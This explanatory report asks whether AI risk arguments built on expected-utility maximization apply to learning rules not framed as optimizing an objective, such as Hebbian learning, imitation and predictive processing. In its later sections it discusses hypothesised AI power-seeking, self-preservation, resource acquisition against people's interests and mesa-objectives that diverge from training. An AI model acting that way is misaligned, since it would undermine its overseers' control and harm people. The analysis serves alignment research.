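# Learning paradigms not framed as optimizing an objective, and what they mean for AI alignment

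## Three senses of optimization, and expected utility

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence are about an agent that gives each possible outcome a value and takes the action with the highest value on average. Decision theorists call this maximizing expected utility. According to these arguments, such an agent would gather power and resist correction. But engineers have built few AI systems by writing down a table of values to maximize. Do the arguments still apply to an AI that nobody built to maximize anything?

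Researchers usually describe five families of learning in terms other than optimizing an objective. In Hebbian learning, the connection between two units grows stronger when both are active together. An energy-based model gives each configuration of its parts a number, which is low when the parts fit together well, and settles into configurations with low numbers. Predictive processing treats a brain or a network as constantly predicting its own input and using the errors to correct itself. Imitation learning copies recorded behaviour, and its largest example is the training of language models on human text. In in-context learning, a trained network picks up a new task from examples in its input without changing its internal settings.

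Whether any of these escapes the arguments depends a good deal on what "optimize" means.

### Parameters, losses and policies

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or weights. Training changes these numbers using a learning rule. Most often the programmer picks a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing, and lowers it by *gradient descent*. This method repeatedly computes the gradient, the direction of change in the parameters that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way.

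Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* describes a program that finds the square root of two by adjusting one number, *x*. The loss is (*x*² − 2)², which is zero when *x*² equals 2, and its slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). Each step subtracts 0.001 times the slope from *x*. If *x* starts at 1, the slope is −4, so *x* moves to 1.004. The slope there is about −3.98, so *x* moves to roughly 1.008, and it continues this way until it settles near 1.41421. If someone changes *x* to 3 halfway through, it still settles near the same value but takes longer.

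The procedure is the same with more parameters. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a chess network with 270 million parameters. The loss measured the gap between the network's estimate of how good a move was and the estimate from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Their program plays the legal move with the network's highest estimate. A rule like this, which determines what a system does from what it has observed, is called a *policy*.

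Often nobody has a list of right answers to train on. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the learning rule makes actions that led to more reward more likely in future. The reward is part of training, and a finished policy can run without it.

### Training, running and steering

In *training-level optimization*, the learning rule reliably improves some objective, as gradient descent does with a loss. In *run-time optimization*, the finished system searches, while it runs, for an output or internal state that scores well on some criterion. A system shows *outcome-directed behaviour* if it steers the outside world toward certain outcomes and adjusts when obstacles appear.

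The best-known definition of the run-time sense in the AI safety literature comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching.

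Flint defines an optimizing system by how it behaves, regardless of its internal structure. Such a system moves predictably from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed along the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does this only weakly, because a barrier can stop it. A system that also includes a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom does it more strongly, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. In this report, "outcome-directed behaviour" means behaviour toward the robot's end of that range.

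Familiar examples show that the three senses can occur separately. Natural selection roughly favours whatever raises reproductive fitness, so it resembles training-level optimization. It produced plants, which follow the responses that selection left in place and do not search through plans. It also produced people, who do plan, often for ends other than fitness, as when a couple decides not to have children. (Hubinger and colleagues use this analogy but warn that it does not hold up under close scrutiny.) An old-fashioned chess engine with a hand-written formula for scoring positions has had no training, yet it searches through many continuations before each move. A thermostat has neither training nor search, but it is outcome-directed in a small way, because it runs the heating for longer when a window is open.

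Suppose someone ran the chess engine on every possible position and printed the best moves in an impossibly large book. A player who follows the book does no searching but plays as well as the engine, even against unusual moves. An opponent who sees only the moves can't tell whether they came from the book or the engine.

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski objects for similar reasons to reserving the word "optimizer" for systems that search, and distinguishes selection from control. A selection process can try many candidates, get feedback on each and keep the best, as gradient descent does with settings of the weights. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world and has to choose well at each step. The best-known way to build a powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as in a chess program, but Demski suspects that controllers become agent-like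 before they reach that point. A controller without a search might still push the world hard in a bad direction, though not by working out a treacherous plan in advance. If so, showing that a network runs no internal search addresses the worry about deliberate scheming but leaves much of the worry about bad outcomes.

### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes systems that search now from systems that use the results of earlier searches. Let *x* be a situation, *a* a possible answer and *S*(*a*, *x*) the answer's score. Given *x*, a *direct* optimizer searches for the *a* that maximizes *S*(*a*, *x*). An *amortized* optimizer, which resembles the imaginary book of moves, starts from a set of situations paired with good answers, (*x*₁, *a*₁), (*x*₂, *a*₂) and so on. Training sets the parameters *φ* of a function *f*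 so that *f*(*xᵢ*; *φ*) is close to *aᵢ* across the whole set. Given a new *x*, the system computes *f*(*x*; *φ*) instead of searching. The term comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Here, training takes a lot of computation, which is spread over many later answers that each take little.

The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is about the purest large-scale example. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, which does search, rate every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion ratings and took about 8,864 days of engine time. The trained network does not look ahead at future positions, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the test puzzles began from a position in the training data and the largest network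 solved 95.4% of the puzzles. The weights had come to encode something like Stockfish's judgement, but not all of it, since the network rated 2299 against other programs while the version of Stockfish used to train it rated 2713.

The program still does a one-step search, because it scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, though the network itself does no search. The team also trained a variant that outputs a move directly.

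In reinforcement learning, the distinction roughly matches an older one between model-based methods, which plan with a model of the environment, and model-free methods, which learn a policy or a table of values directly. Many strong systems combine the two. People seem to combine them too, acting from habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important enough.

Millidge concludes that amortized systems are less likely than direct optimizers to make sudden leaps in ability. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can arrive at behaviour unlike anything it has done before, whereas an amortized system's behaviour in a new situation depends on how its learned function generalizes, and so should stay close to its training data. This argument seems right for a system trained once on a fixed set of answers, but it is much weaker for systems that generate their own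 training data. Leela Chess Zero, a neural chess engine, learns from games against itself in which a search guided by the network picks the moves. The network then trains to match the weight the search gave each move, which makes it a better guide for the next search. Each round amortizes the previous round of direct optimization, and the network's ability is not limited by a human data set.

### Mesa-optimizers

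Training might also produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") because it runs its own optimization process, possibly for an objective different from the training objective. They call the training process the *base optimizer*. In their toy example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things earn identical rewards in training. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the first would head for the doors and the second for the furniture, each as competently as before.

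In 2019 this was a hypothesis with no learned examples of the agentic kind. The best evidence since then comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. The network had learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in model of its rules. To count as planning, it had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's internal activity where it would later push each box. On some levels, a promising route appeared in that activity and was then replaced by a longer one that worked. When the researchers changed the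 internal plan, the network's moves changed accordingly.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the weights of a similar network in detail. Particular channels in the network's internal state hold the planned path of a box. Learned filters extend the path forward from the box and backward from the target. If the path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it. Wiping the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, while wiping the 37 channels that hold no path lowered it by 10.5%.

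Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. It is hard to dispute that the network searches. Whether it has the "explicitly represented objective" that the definition requires is more open to argument, because that depends on reading the strength of a path's activity as an evaluation of the path. On that reading, the network's objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels include no such penalty. The network favours short routes because a short path connects box to target sooner. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that the network's internal criterion is not a copy of the training one. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

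Millidge expected strong search to be difficult inside a network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, and easier across many passes, as when a language model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. Leela's network has 15 layers and no loops, and earlier work had found that it represents moves some way ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, checked which move the network favoured at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move, and 23,601 that the network solved. The look-ahead worked normally in the failed puzzles, but late layers had shifted toward safe, quiet moves. When the researchers pushed the network's activity in the opposite direction, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. So some look-ahead fits into a single pass,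 but finding it is not enough to predict what the system will do.

### Expected utility

Expected utility describes a pattern in an agent's preferences, not how the agent produces them, so it fits none of the three senses of optimization.

The theory concerns *lotteries*, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. If a lottery *L* gives outcome *xᵢ* with probability *pᵢ*, and the agent assigns that outcome a utility *u*(*xᵢ*), then

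EU(*L*) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + … + *pₙu*(*xₙ*).

Suppose a day at the beach has utility 10, a museum 6 and staying at home 0. A coin flip between the beach and home has expected utility 5, so the agent chooses the museum. If the chance of the beach rises to 70%, the gamble has expected utility 7, so the agent takes it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who developed the theory in the 1940s, treated the probabilities as objective chances. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, many later theorists take them to be the agent's own degrees of belief.

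Where do the utilities come from? Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the formula for some *u* exactly when they obey four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent that likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- **Continuity.** If *A* is better than *B* and *B* better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. In the example that gamble has a 60% chance of the beach, which is what it means for the museum to have utility 6 on a scale from 0 to 10.
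- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, whether it holds depends on what "preference" means. If preferences are only a record of choices, completeness holds automatically, since an agent that has to choose will choose something. But if preferences are an agent's considered judgements about which option is better, the agent may have no view on some pairs. A language model made to answer "A" or "B" will print a letter whether or not it has such a judgement, so we can't tell from the letter alone whether it reflects one.

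Independence implies that a lottery over two outcomes can never be better than both of them. Suppose *A* is at least as good as *B*, and take any gamble between the two. By independence, replacing *B* with *A* in the gamble cannot make it worse, and the result is *A* for certain. So the gamble is no better than *A*. The formula gives the same result because an average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one.

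Sensible people appear to break this rule. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer to toss a coin for it rather than give it to either child outright. Defenders of the theory reply that the parent cares about fairness, so "Ann gets it after a fair toss" and "Ann gets it because I picked her" are different outcomes with different utilities. That is reasonable in this case, but if we can add outcomes whenever a choice doesn't fit the theory, every pattern of choice will fit. The parent then counts as an expected-utility maximizer only in a trivial sense that would also apply to a bottle cap. An experimenter testing for violations, in a person or a language model, has to fix the list of outcomes before offering the gamble.

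## When a learning rule counts as optimizing something

If an observer may choose the objective after seeing what a learning rule does, some objective will nearly always fit. Gradient descent plainly optimizes something, because the programmer wrote down the loss first. It is less clear whether a rule optimizes anything when someone borrowed it from neuroscience, or adjusted it until it worked, without deriving it from a loss.

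Some mathematical tests of whether a learning rule optimizes something do not depend on what anyone intended. The rule moves the parameters *θ* = (*θ*₁, …, *θₙ*) in the direction *g*(*θ*). We assume that *g* is smooth and that the steps are small enough to treat the parameters as moving along a continuous path.

### The symmetry test

The strictest test is whether the rule is plain gradient descent on some function *L*. If it is, each component of the update is *gᵢ* = −∂*L*/∂*θᵢ*. Differentiating *L* by *θᵢ* and then *θⱼ* gives the same result as the reverse order, so for every pair of parameters

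∂*gᵢ*/∂*θⱼ* = ∂*gⱼ*/∂*θᵢ*.

In other words, the matrix of the rule's partial derivatives has to be symmetric. If raising weight A increases weight B's rate of change, raising B by the same amount must increase A's rate of change equally.

The two-parameter rule *g*(*x*, *y*) = (−*x* + *y*, −*x* − *y*) moves in the direction (−1, −1) at (1, 0), and its path spirals into the origin. If the rule were plain gradient descent on any function, ∂*g*₁/∂*y* and ∂*g*₂/∂*x* would be equal, but they are 1 and −1.

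The converse holds if the space of parameters is simply connected, which means that any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the space. One can then recover *L* by adding up the updates along a path from a fixed starting point, because symmetry guarantees that every path to the same endpoint gives the same total. The converse can fail in a plane with the origin missing, which is not simply connected. The rule (−*y*, *x*)/(*x*² + *y*²) is symmetric everywhere in that plane, but it moves the parameters in circles around the origin, so it has no *L*.

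Some rules that engineers describe as gradient methods fail the test. In reinforcement learning, a *discount factor* *γ* between 0 and 1 makes a reward *t* steps away count for only *γᵗ* of its value. *Policy gradient* methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected discounted reward, but many programs leave out one of the discount factors in the formula. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In their counterexample, an agent makes two choices in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if it picks the first option both times. It does so with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, each with its own parameter. One cross-derivative is *γp*₁(1−*p*₁)*p*₂(1−*p*₂) and the other is the same without the *γ*, so they match only if there is no discounting. (Oja's rule, a form of Hebbian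 learning, and contrastive divergence, a way to train energy-based models, fail the test too.)

### Quantities that fall along the path

A rule that fails the symmetry test can still decrease some quantity at every step. Small steps in half of all directions would decrease it, and plain gradient descent takes only the steepest. A weaker test is therefore whether there is any quantity that decreases for as long as the rule keeps changing the parameters. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *Lyapunov function*.

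The spiral has one, *L* = ½(*x*² + *y*²), which is half the squared distance from the origin. Its rate of change is *x*(−*x* + *y*) + *y*(−*x* − *y*) = −(*x*² + *y*²), which is negative everywhere except at the origin, where the rule stops.

Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has the same structure. It estimates how much reward will follow each state by moving the estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) analyzes the version in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. The average update is a matrix times the displacement of the weights from the point where the rule settles. The matrix need not be symmetric, so the update need not be a gradient. But the matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a part that pushes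 at right angles to the displacement, and only the symmetric part affects progress toward the settling point. That part is, up to a constant, the gradient of a quadratic that combines the errors in the estimates with the errors in their differences between successive states. The distance to the settling point therefore shrinks steadily on average. This guarantee doesn't hold when a neural network replaces the weighted sum, and the method can then diverge.

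### The natural-gradient theorem

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024) that, under mild conditions, any learning rule that lowers a loss is gradient descent under a suitable definition of distance. They developed the result further in *Effective Learning Rules as Natural Gradient Descent* (2026).

Which way down is steepest depends on what counts as a step of length one. *Natural gradient descent* allows the measure of length to vary from place to place. A symmetric matrix *M* sets the measure, and the update becomes

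*g* = −*M*⁻¹∇*L*,

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss. The matrix has to be *positive definite*, meaning that *v*·*Mv* is above zero for every nonzero vector *v*. Such a matrix never turns a vector by 90 degrees or more.

Let *d* = −∇*L* be the direction straight downhill, and let *ψ* be the angle between *d* and the update *g*. The loss falls along the path exactly when *d*·*g* > 0, that is, when *ψ* is less than 90 degrees. In that case the following matrix works:

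*M* = *ddᵀ*/(*d*·*g*) + *u*₁*u*₁ᵀ + … + *uₙ*₋₁*uₙ*₋₁ᵀ.

Here *ddᵀ* is the matrix with *dᵢdⱼ* in row *i* and column *j*, and the *u*'s are independent vectors at right angles to *g*. Multiplying *M* by *g* makes every *u* term zero, so *Mg* = *d*(*d*·*g*)/(*d*·*g*) = *d*, which rearranges to the formula for natural gradient descent. *M* is positive definite because *v*·*Mv* is a sum of squares, (*v*·*d*)²/(*d*·*g*) + (*v*·*u*₁)² + …, which is zero only if *v* is at right angles to *d* and to every *u*. Only multiples of *g* are at right angles to every *u*, and *g* is not at right angles to *d*, so the sum is zero only when *v* is zero.

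There are infinitely many choices of the *u*'s, and Shoji and colleagues show that every suitable matrix has this form. They also find the one that distorts distances least. A matrix's *condition number* is the ratio of the largest to the smallest factor by which it stretches a vector, and the lowest achievable value here is

(1 + |sin *ψ*|)/(1 − |sin *ψ*|).

This is 1 if the update points straight downhill, about 1.4 if it is 10 degrees off, and about 131 if it is 80 degrees off.

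For the spiral at (1, 0), *d* is (−1, 0) and *g* is (−1, −1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the condition number is 1.707/0.293, or about 5.8. The best matrix has rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and multiplying it by (−1, −1) gives (−1, 0). At (0, 1), the best matrix has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). The matrix has to vary between points because the only fixed matrix that works at both is not symmetric.

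Under real learning rules, the loss often rises temporarily. Suppose it runs 10, 11, 9, 10, 8, 9. It rises at every other step, but it is always lower than it was two steps earlier. The averages of neighbouring values are 10.5, 10, 9.5, 9 and 8.5, which fall at every step. In general, if the loss at time *t* + *m* is always below the loss at time *t*, the average over a window of length *m* changes at the rate (*L*(*t*+*m*) − *L*(*t*))/*m*, which is negative. Shoji and colleagues apply the theorem to this average instead of the loss itself.

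The step size also matters. Shoji and colleagues give the example of a rule that adds 2π to a single parameter at every step, starting from zero, with the loss −*θ* + 2 sin *θ*. Each step lowers the loss by 2π. But the slope is +1 at the start of every step, so the update points uphill and can't be written as a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient.

Without its inward pull, the spiral rule becomes (*y*, −*x*). From (1, 0), it moves around a circle and returns to where it started. No quantity can fall steadily along this path, because it must return to its old value at (1, 0), and the same is true of an average. This rule could arise from two learners, one adjusting *x* to raise the product *xy* and the other adjusting *y* to lower it. Each follows its own gradient exactly, but together they go in circles, so a system made of optimizers need not be optimizing anything as a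 whole.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the loss falls. If it does, the angle between the update and the negative gradient is below 90 degrees, so a suitable matrix exists for writing the update as natural gradient descent. Calling a rule natural gradient descent on *L* therefore adds hardly anything to saying that it lowers *L*. Shoji and colleagues take their result as formal support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. That seems too strong, since the gradient appears in their result only because they assumed a falling loss.

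Shoji and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work had already established the theorem's mathematical core: a continuous-time system with a strict Lyapunov function follows that function's negative gradient, multiplied by a positive definite matrix. This description does rule out learning rules that cycle through the same states.

The theorem doesn't identify which loss matters. The spiral lowers ½(*x*² + *y*²), but it also lowers *x*² + 2*y*² and infinitely many other bowl-shaped losses centred on the origin. Some rules lower only losses that nobody cares about. A rule that shrinks every weight toward zero erases whatever a network has learned, yet it is plain gradient descent on the sum of the squared weights, so it passes even the symmetry test. Averaging adds more freedom, because the averaged loss at a given setting of the weights is the average of the losses the rule will produce from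 there, and so depends partly on the rule.

A second example from Nota and Thomas shows how misleading it can be to say only that a rule "optimizes." A single parameter sets the probability *p* that an agent picks the first option in every state, and the discount factor is 0, so only the first reward counts toward the discounted objective. That objective is 2*p* − 1, and its gradient is 2*p*(1−*p*). The shortened update is −2*p*(1−*p*), exactly the opposite, so it drives *p* toward 0. There the agent's total undiscounted reward is −99, the worst possible, when it could have been +99. The rule is an exact gradient method, but it lowers the quantity the programmer meant to raise.

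Descriptions of behaviour have the same weakness. The undated wiki page *Defining optimization* notes that one could argue any system was optimizing for exactly the outcome it reached, just as some utility function fits any sequence of choices. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved that every system with inputs and outputs behaves optimally for some goal in some imagined environment. The goal may be trivial, since any behaviour is optimal when success is guaranteed. They also proved that a description in terms of goals and beliefs can uniquely specify a system if and only if the system is deterministic, as a music box would be.

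### Making the claim informative

One remedy is to specify the loss before looking at what the rule does. The angle *ψ* can then be measured, and the result may be bad. Shoji and colleagues did this for feedback alignment, a proposed model of learning in the brain. Ordinary training sends error signals backward through the network's own weights, whereas feedback alignment sends them through fixed random weights. The team used feedback alignment to train a small two-layer network to classify handwritten digits. The network's loss on test images did not fall at every step, but its average over 300 steps did. They suggest judging the random weights by the condition number, with a high number predicting slow learning. The theorem is useful here because digit classification was the task from the start.

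A loss identified after a rule was devised can still count as the rule's objective if people can define it without mentioning the rule. For temporal-difference learning, "distance from wherever the rule ends up" would be a poor objective because it depends on the rule. But Nota and Thomas point out that when the estimates are weighted sums of features, the point where the rule settles also brings a standard measure of prediction error to zero. The estimates' distance from the true values is then at most a known multiple of the smallest distance the features allow.

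*The ground of optimization* uses recovery from disturbance as its test instead. Flint calls the starting points from which a system reaches its targets the *basin of attraction*. A bottle cap fails the test because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Pure rotation fails too, because a point pushed from distance 1 to 1.2 keeps circling at 1.2. The spiral passes because it returns to the origin from any starting point.

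Having a target is different from having a Lyapunov function, and a rule can have either one alone. If a rule raises one weight forever, the negative of that weight is a Lyapunov function, but the weight never settles. A rule that settles into a repeating loop has that loop as its target, but it has no Lyapunov function because no function of the weights can keep decreasing while they repeat the same values.

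The rule that shrinks every weight to zero still passes, because the weights shrink again if someone overwrites them. *Defining optimization* accepts results like this, counting simple attractors as optimizers and agents as a more interesting kind of optimizer. Flint also proposes *retargetability*, meaning that a microscopic change to a system can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can give a robot a different goal, but no tiny change makes a ball roll to a different place. Learning rules differ in a similar way. Gradient descent will train a different network if someone swaps the labels in the data, whereas the shrinking rule drives the weights to zero whatever the data.

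A third approach is to test whether a goal predicts behaviour better than a mechanical description does. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018) start with even odds that a system is an "agent", described by what it optimizes, or a "device", described by how it maps inputs to outputs. They then update the odds according to how well each kind of description predicts what the system does. The goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain a falling stone's parabolic path, but Newton's laws predict it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The move-picking network in AlphaGo, a Go program, plays well even without search. The description "it wants to win" is far shorter than a mechanical description of the network, which is a huge list of weights.

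By this standard, a network can count as optimizing something even when the rule that trained it does not. The rule can often be written in one line, so describing it with an objective is useful only if that helps us predict something the formula doesn't make obvious, such as where the weights will end up. The network may have billions of parameters, so even a rough description of its goal can be the best available way to predict what it will do.

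*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system's goal-directedness by how much assuming a goal improves predictions of its behavior. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes toward it 80% of the time. A forecaster who assumes the mouse wants the cheese but errs 20% of the time gives its moves an average log-probability of −0.50. A forecaster who gives each direction equal probability gets −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the basic score doesn't distinguish seeking a goal from avoiding it.

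A mouse that always turns left would score 0 for the goal of reaching cheese but the maximum of 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. Investigators therefore still need to choose the candidate goals in advance. Because the score compares a goal's predictions with random guessing, a high score does not show that the goal predicts the mouse's behavior better than "always turns left" does.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no such measure is objective, because these measures capture only how well a formal model fits a system. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, random moves work as well as optimal ones. Whether the mouse then counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. This seems right, but it only partly weakens the measures, since people who agree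 on a model can still compare systems within it.

Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it within a certain time behave the same as long as every win comes within that time. The maze agent from *Risks from Learned Optimization* poses the same difficulty, because testing it in more mazes with red doors would not show whether it seeks doors or red things.

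## What the expected-utility arguments about AI risk assume

A common argument for expecting advanced AI to seek power holds that a capable agent won't let others exploit inconsistencies in its preferences, so it will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. Such an agent would find survival and resources useful under almost any utility function, and might pursue them at people's expense. To apply this to machine learning, the argument also assumes that a system trained on an objective will adopt that objective, or at least some lasting goal. A system could satisfy some of these assumptions without the others.

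### The exploitation argument

Stephen Omohundro outlined the consistency argument in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. It relies on *money pumps*, which are series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee it a loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) describes an agent that violates transitivity because it prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana and an apple to a carrot. It starts with an apple and will pay a penny to swap what it has for anything it prefers.

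1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana.
2. It pays a penny to swap the banana for a carrot.
3. It pays a penny to swap the carrot for an apple.

The agent has its apple back but has lost three pence, and the trader can start again. If violating any of the four axioms exposed an agent to a pump like this, and if competent agents avoided all such pumps, then competent agents would obey the axioms and behave as expected-utility maximizers. Bales rejects both conditions.

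Nobody has found a money pump that exploits violations of continuity. Suppose an agent violates that axiom because it refuses any gamble that includes a particular disaster, however unlikely the disaster is. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of the disaster, and also to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be a poor use of money, but the agent gets a little safety for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss.

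Elliott Thornley, in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), argues that the money-pump argument for completeness fails too. Suppose an agent prefers a piano to the same piano with a scratch, and has no view on how either compares with a boat. It might swap the piano for the boat and then the boat for the scratched piano, which is a sure loss. But it can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then keep the boat, and could still have no view on how boats compare with pianos. Bales suspects that the argument does succeed for his purpose, which is to model an AI's behaviour. Thornley asks whether an AI would actually decide by maximizing expected utility, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

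Competent agents might not avoid every money pump. Company boards are under strong commercial pressure to decide well, yet many of them vote by majority, which can produce cycles. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, although each director's own ranking is consistent. Boards survive this, probably because running a pump is difficult in practice. The trader has to know the agent's preferences and have the right goods to offer. Lying to the agent is often easier, and it works on perfectly consistent agents as well. Consistency also takes computation and training effort that could have gone into, for example, understanding the stock market better.

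Bales therefore draws a weaker conclusion, that training will push AI systems toward roughly maximizing expected utility, mostly in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. That seems right, but it means the strength of the push depends on the details of training.

The axioms also rule out very little if we can redescribe outcomes freely, as with the parent and the sweet. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this reply to the argument in 2018, using utilities over whole histories. If we assign utility 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history, then even a robot that only twitches maximizes expected utility. The agent with the apple can count as a maximizer too, if it likes bananas best at the first trade, carrots best at the second and apples best at the third. So knowing only that a future AI will maximize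 expected utility doesn't let us predict what it will do.

Defenders of the argument can answer that people will pay for profits, cures and working software, not for a robot that twitches, so they will train agents that care about states of the world. If utility depends only on what the agent has at the end, the three trades are a mistake again. Bales accepts that limits like this on the utility function would make the argument informative. For risk, the most important limits are those on the utility function's scope. An agent that gets 1 unit of utility for every chess game it wins, anywhere and at any time, can always gain more by winning another game, so it could always use more resources.

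This answer has some force, but it no longer depends much on the theorem. The money pump argument already assumed that the agent cares how many pence it ends up with, since otherwise being three pence short is no loss. Useful agents can also care about more than results. A trading program could value both profit and staying within the law, so its utility would depend on its actions as well as on the final balance.

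*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an undated forum essay, reconstructs a stronger version of the answer from Yudkowsky's published dialogues. In this version, he argues that a system that does useful work across many tasks must have some stable criterion for choosing what to do. If effective thinking is a search for results that score well on such a criterion, then a capable system will have something close to a utility function over states of the world. The essay responds that the criterion could simply be to do the requested task helpfully and honestly. An assistant might work to get one user to a meeting next Thursday, and then investigate a scientific question for someone else. It applies the same standard both times, but the outcome it works toward comes from the request, and it need not want any particular outcome in every conversation. Whether training produces assistants like this is an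 open question that money-pump arguments can't settle.

### Instrumental convergence

Even an agent with clear preferences about the world needs a reason to seek power. Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason in 2012. Across a wide range of goals and situations, some intermediate aims, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources, would improve an agent's chances of achieving its goal. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

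Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two claims in this statement, and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

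Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent without Goal Pursuit being true in any alarming form. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even stronger claim, since most people want some money and influence but hardly any want to rule the world.

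An AI that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned, but it doesn't threaten humanity. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would. An agent might give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or it might value something else so much that achievable gains would outweigh that loss. He doubts that training will produce either kind in capable systems, because language models understand moral reasons well. To illustrate, he asked GPT-4o about Stuart Russell's scenario, in which an AI gives every living person tumours in order to test cancer treatments faster. The model refused to do this and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because it shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan when a user describes one, but there may be nobody asking an agent such questions during a long task.

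Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a more general defence of instrumental convergence. He imagines an agent moving through a decision tree with a finite number of outcomes. At each position, the agent can bring about any of a set of lotteries over those outcomes. Tarsney assumes, rather than argues, that the agent maximizes expected utility, because he doubts the exploitation argument. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utility function at random under three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is, every region of possible utility functions must have positive probability, and the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

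If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. The extra lotteries don't make the position worse, and for some utility functions one of them is the best available. If the larger set also surrounds the smaller one, so that from any lottery in the smaller set the agent could shift a little probability in any direction, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1, because it could always move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Survival roughly fits this pattern. A destroyed agent has only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and a surviving agent can usually do nothing too.

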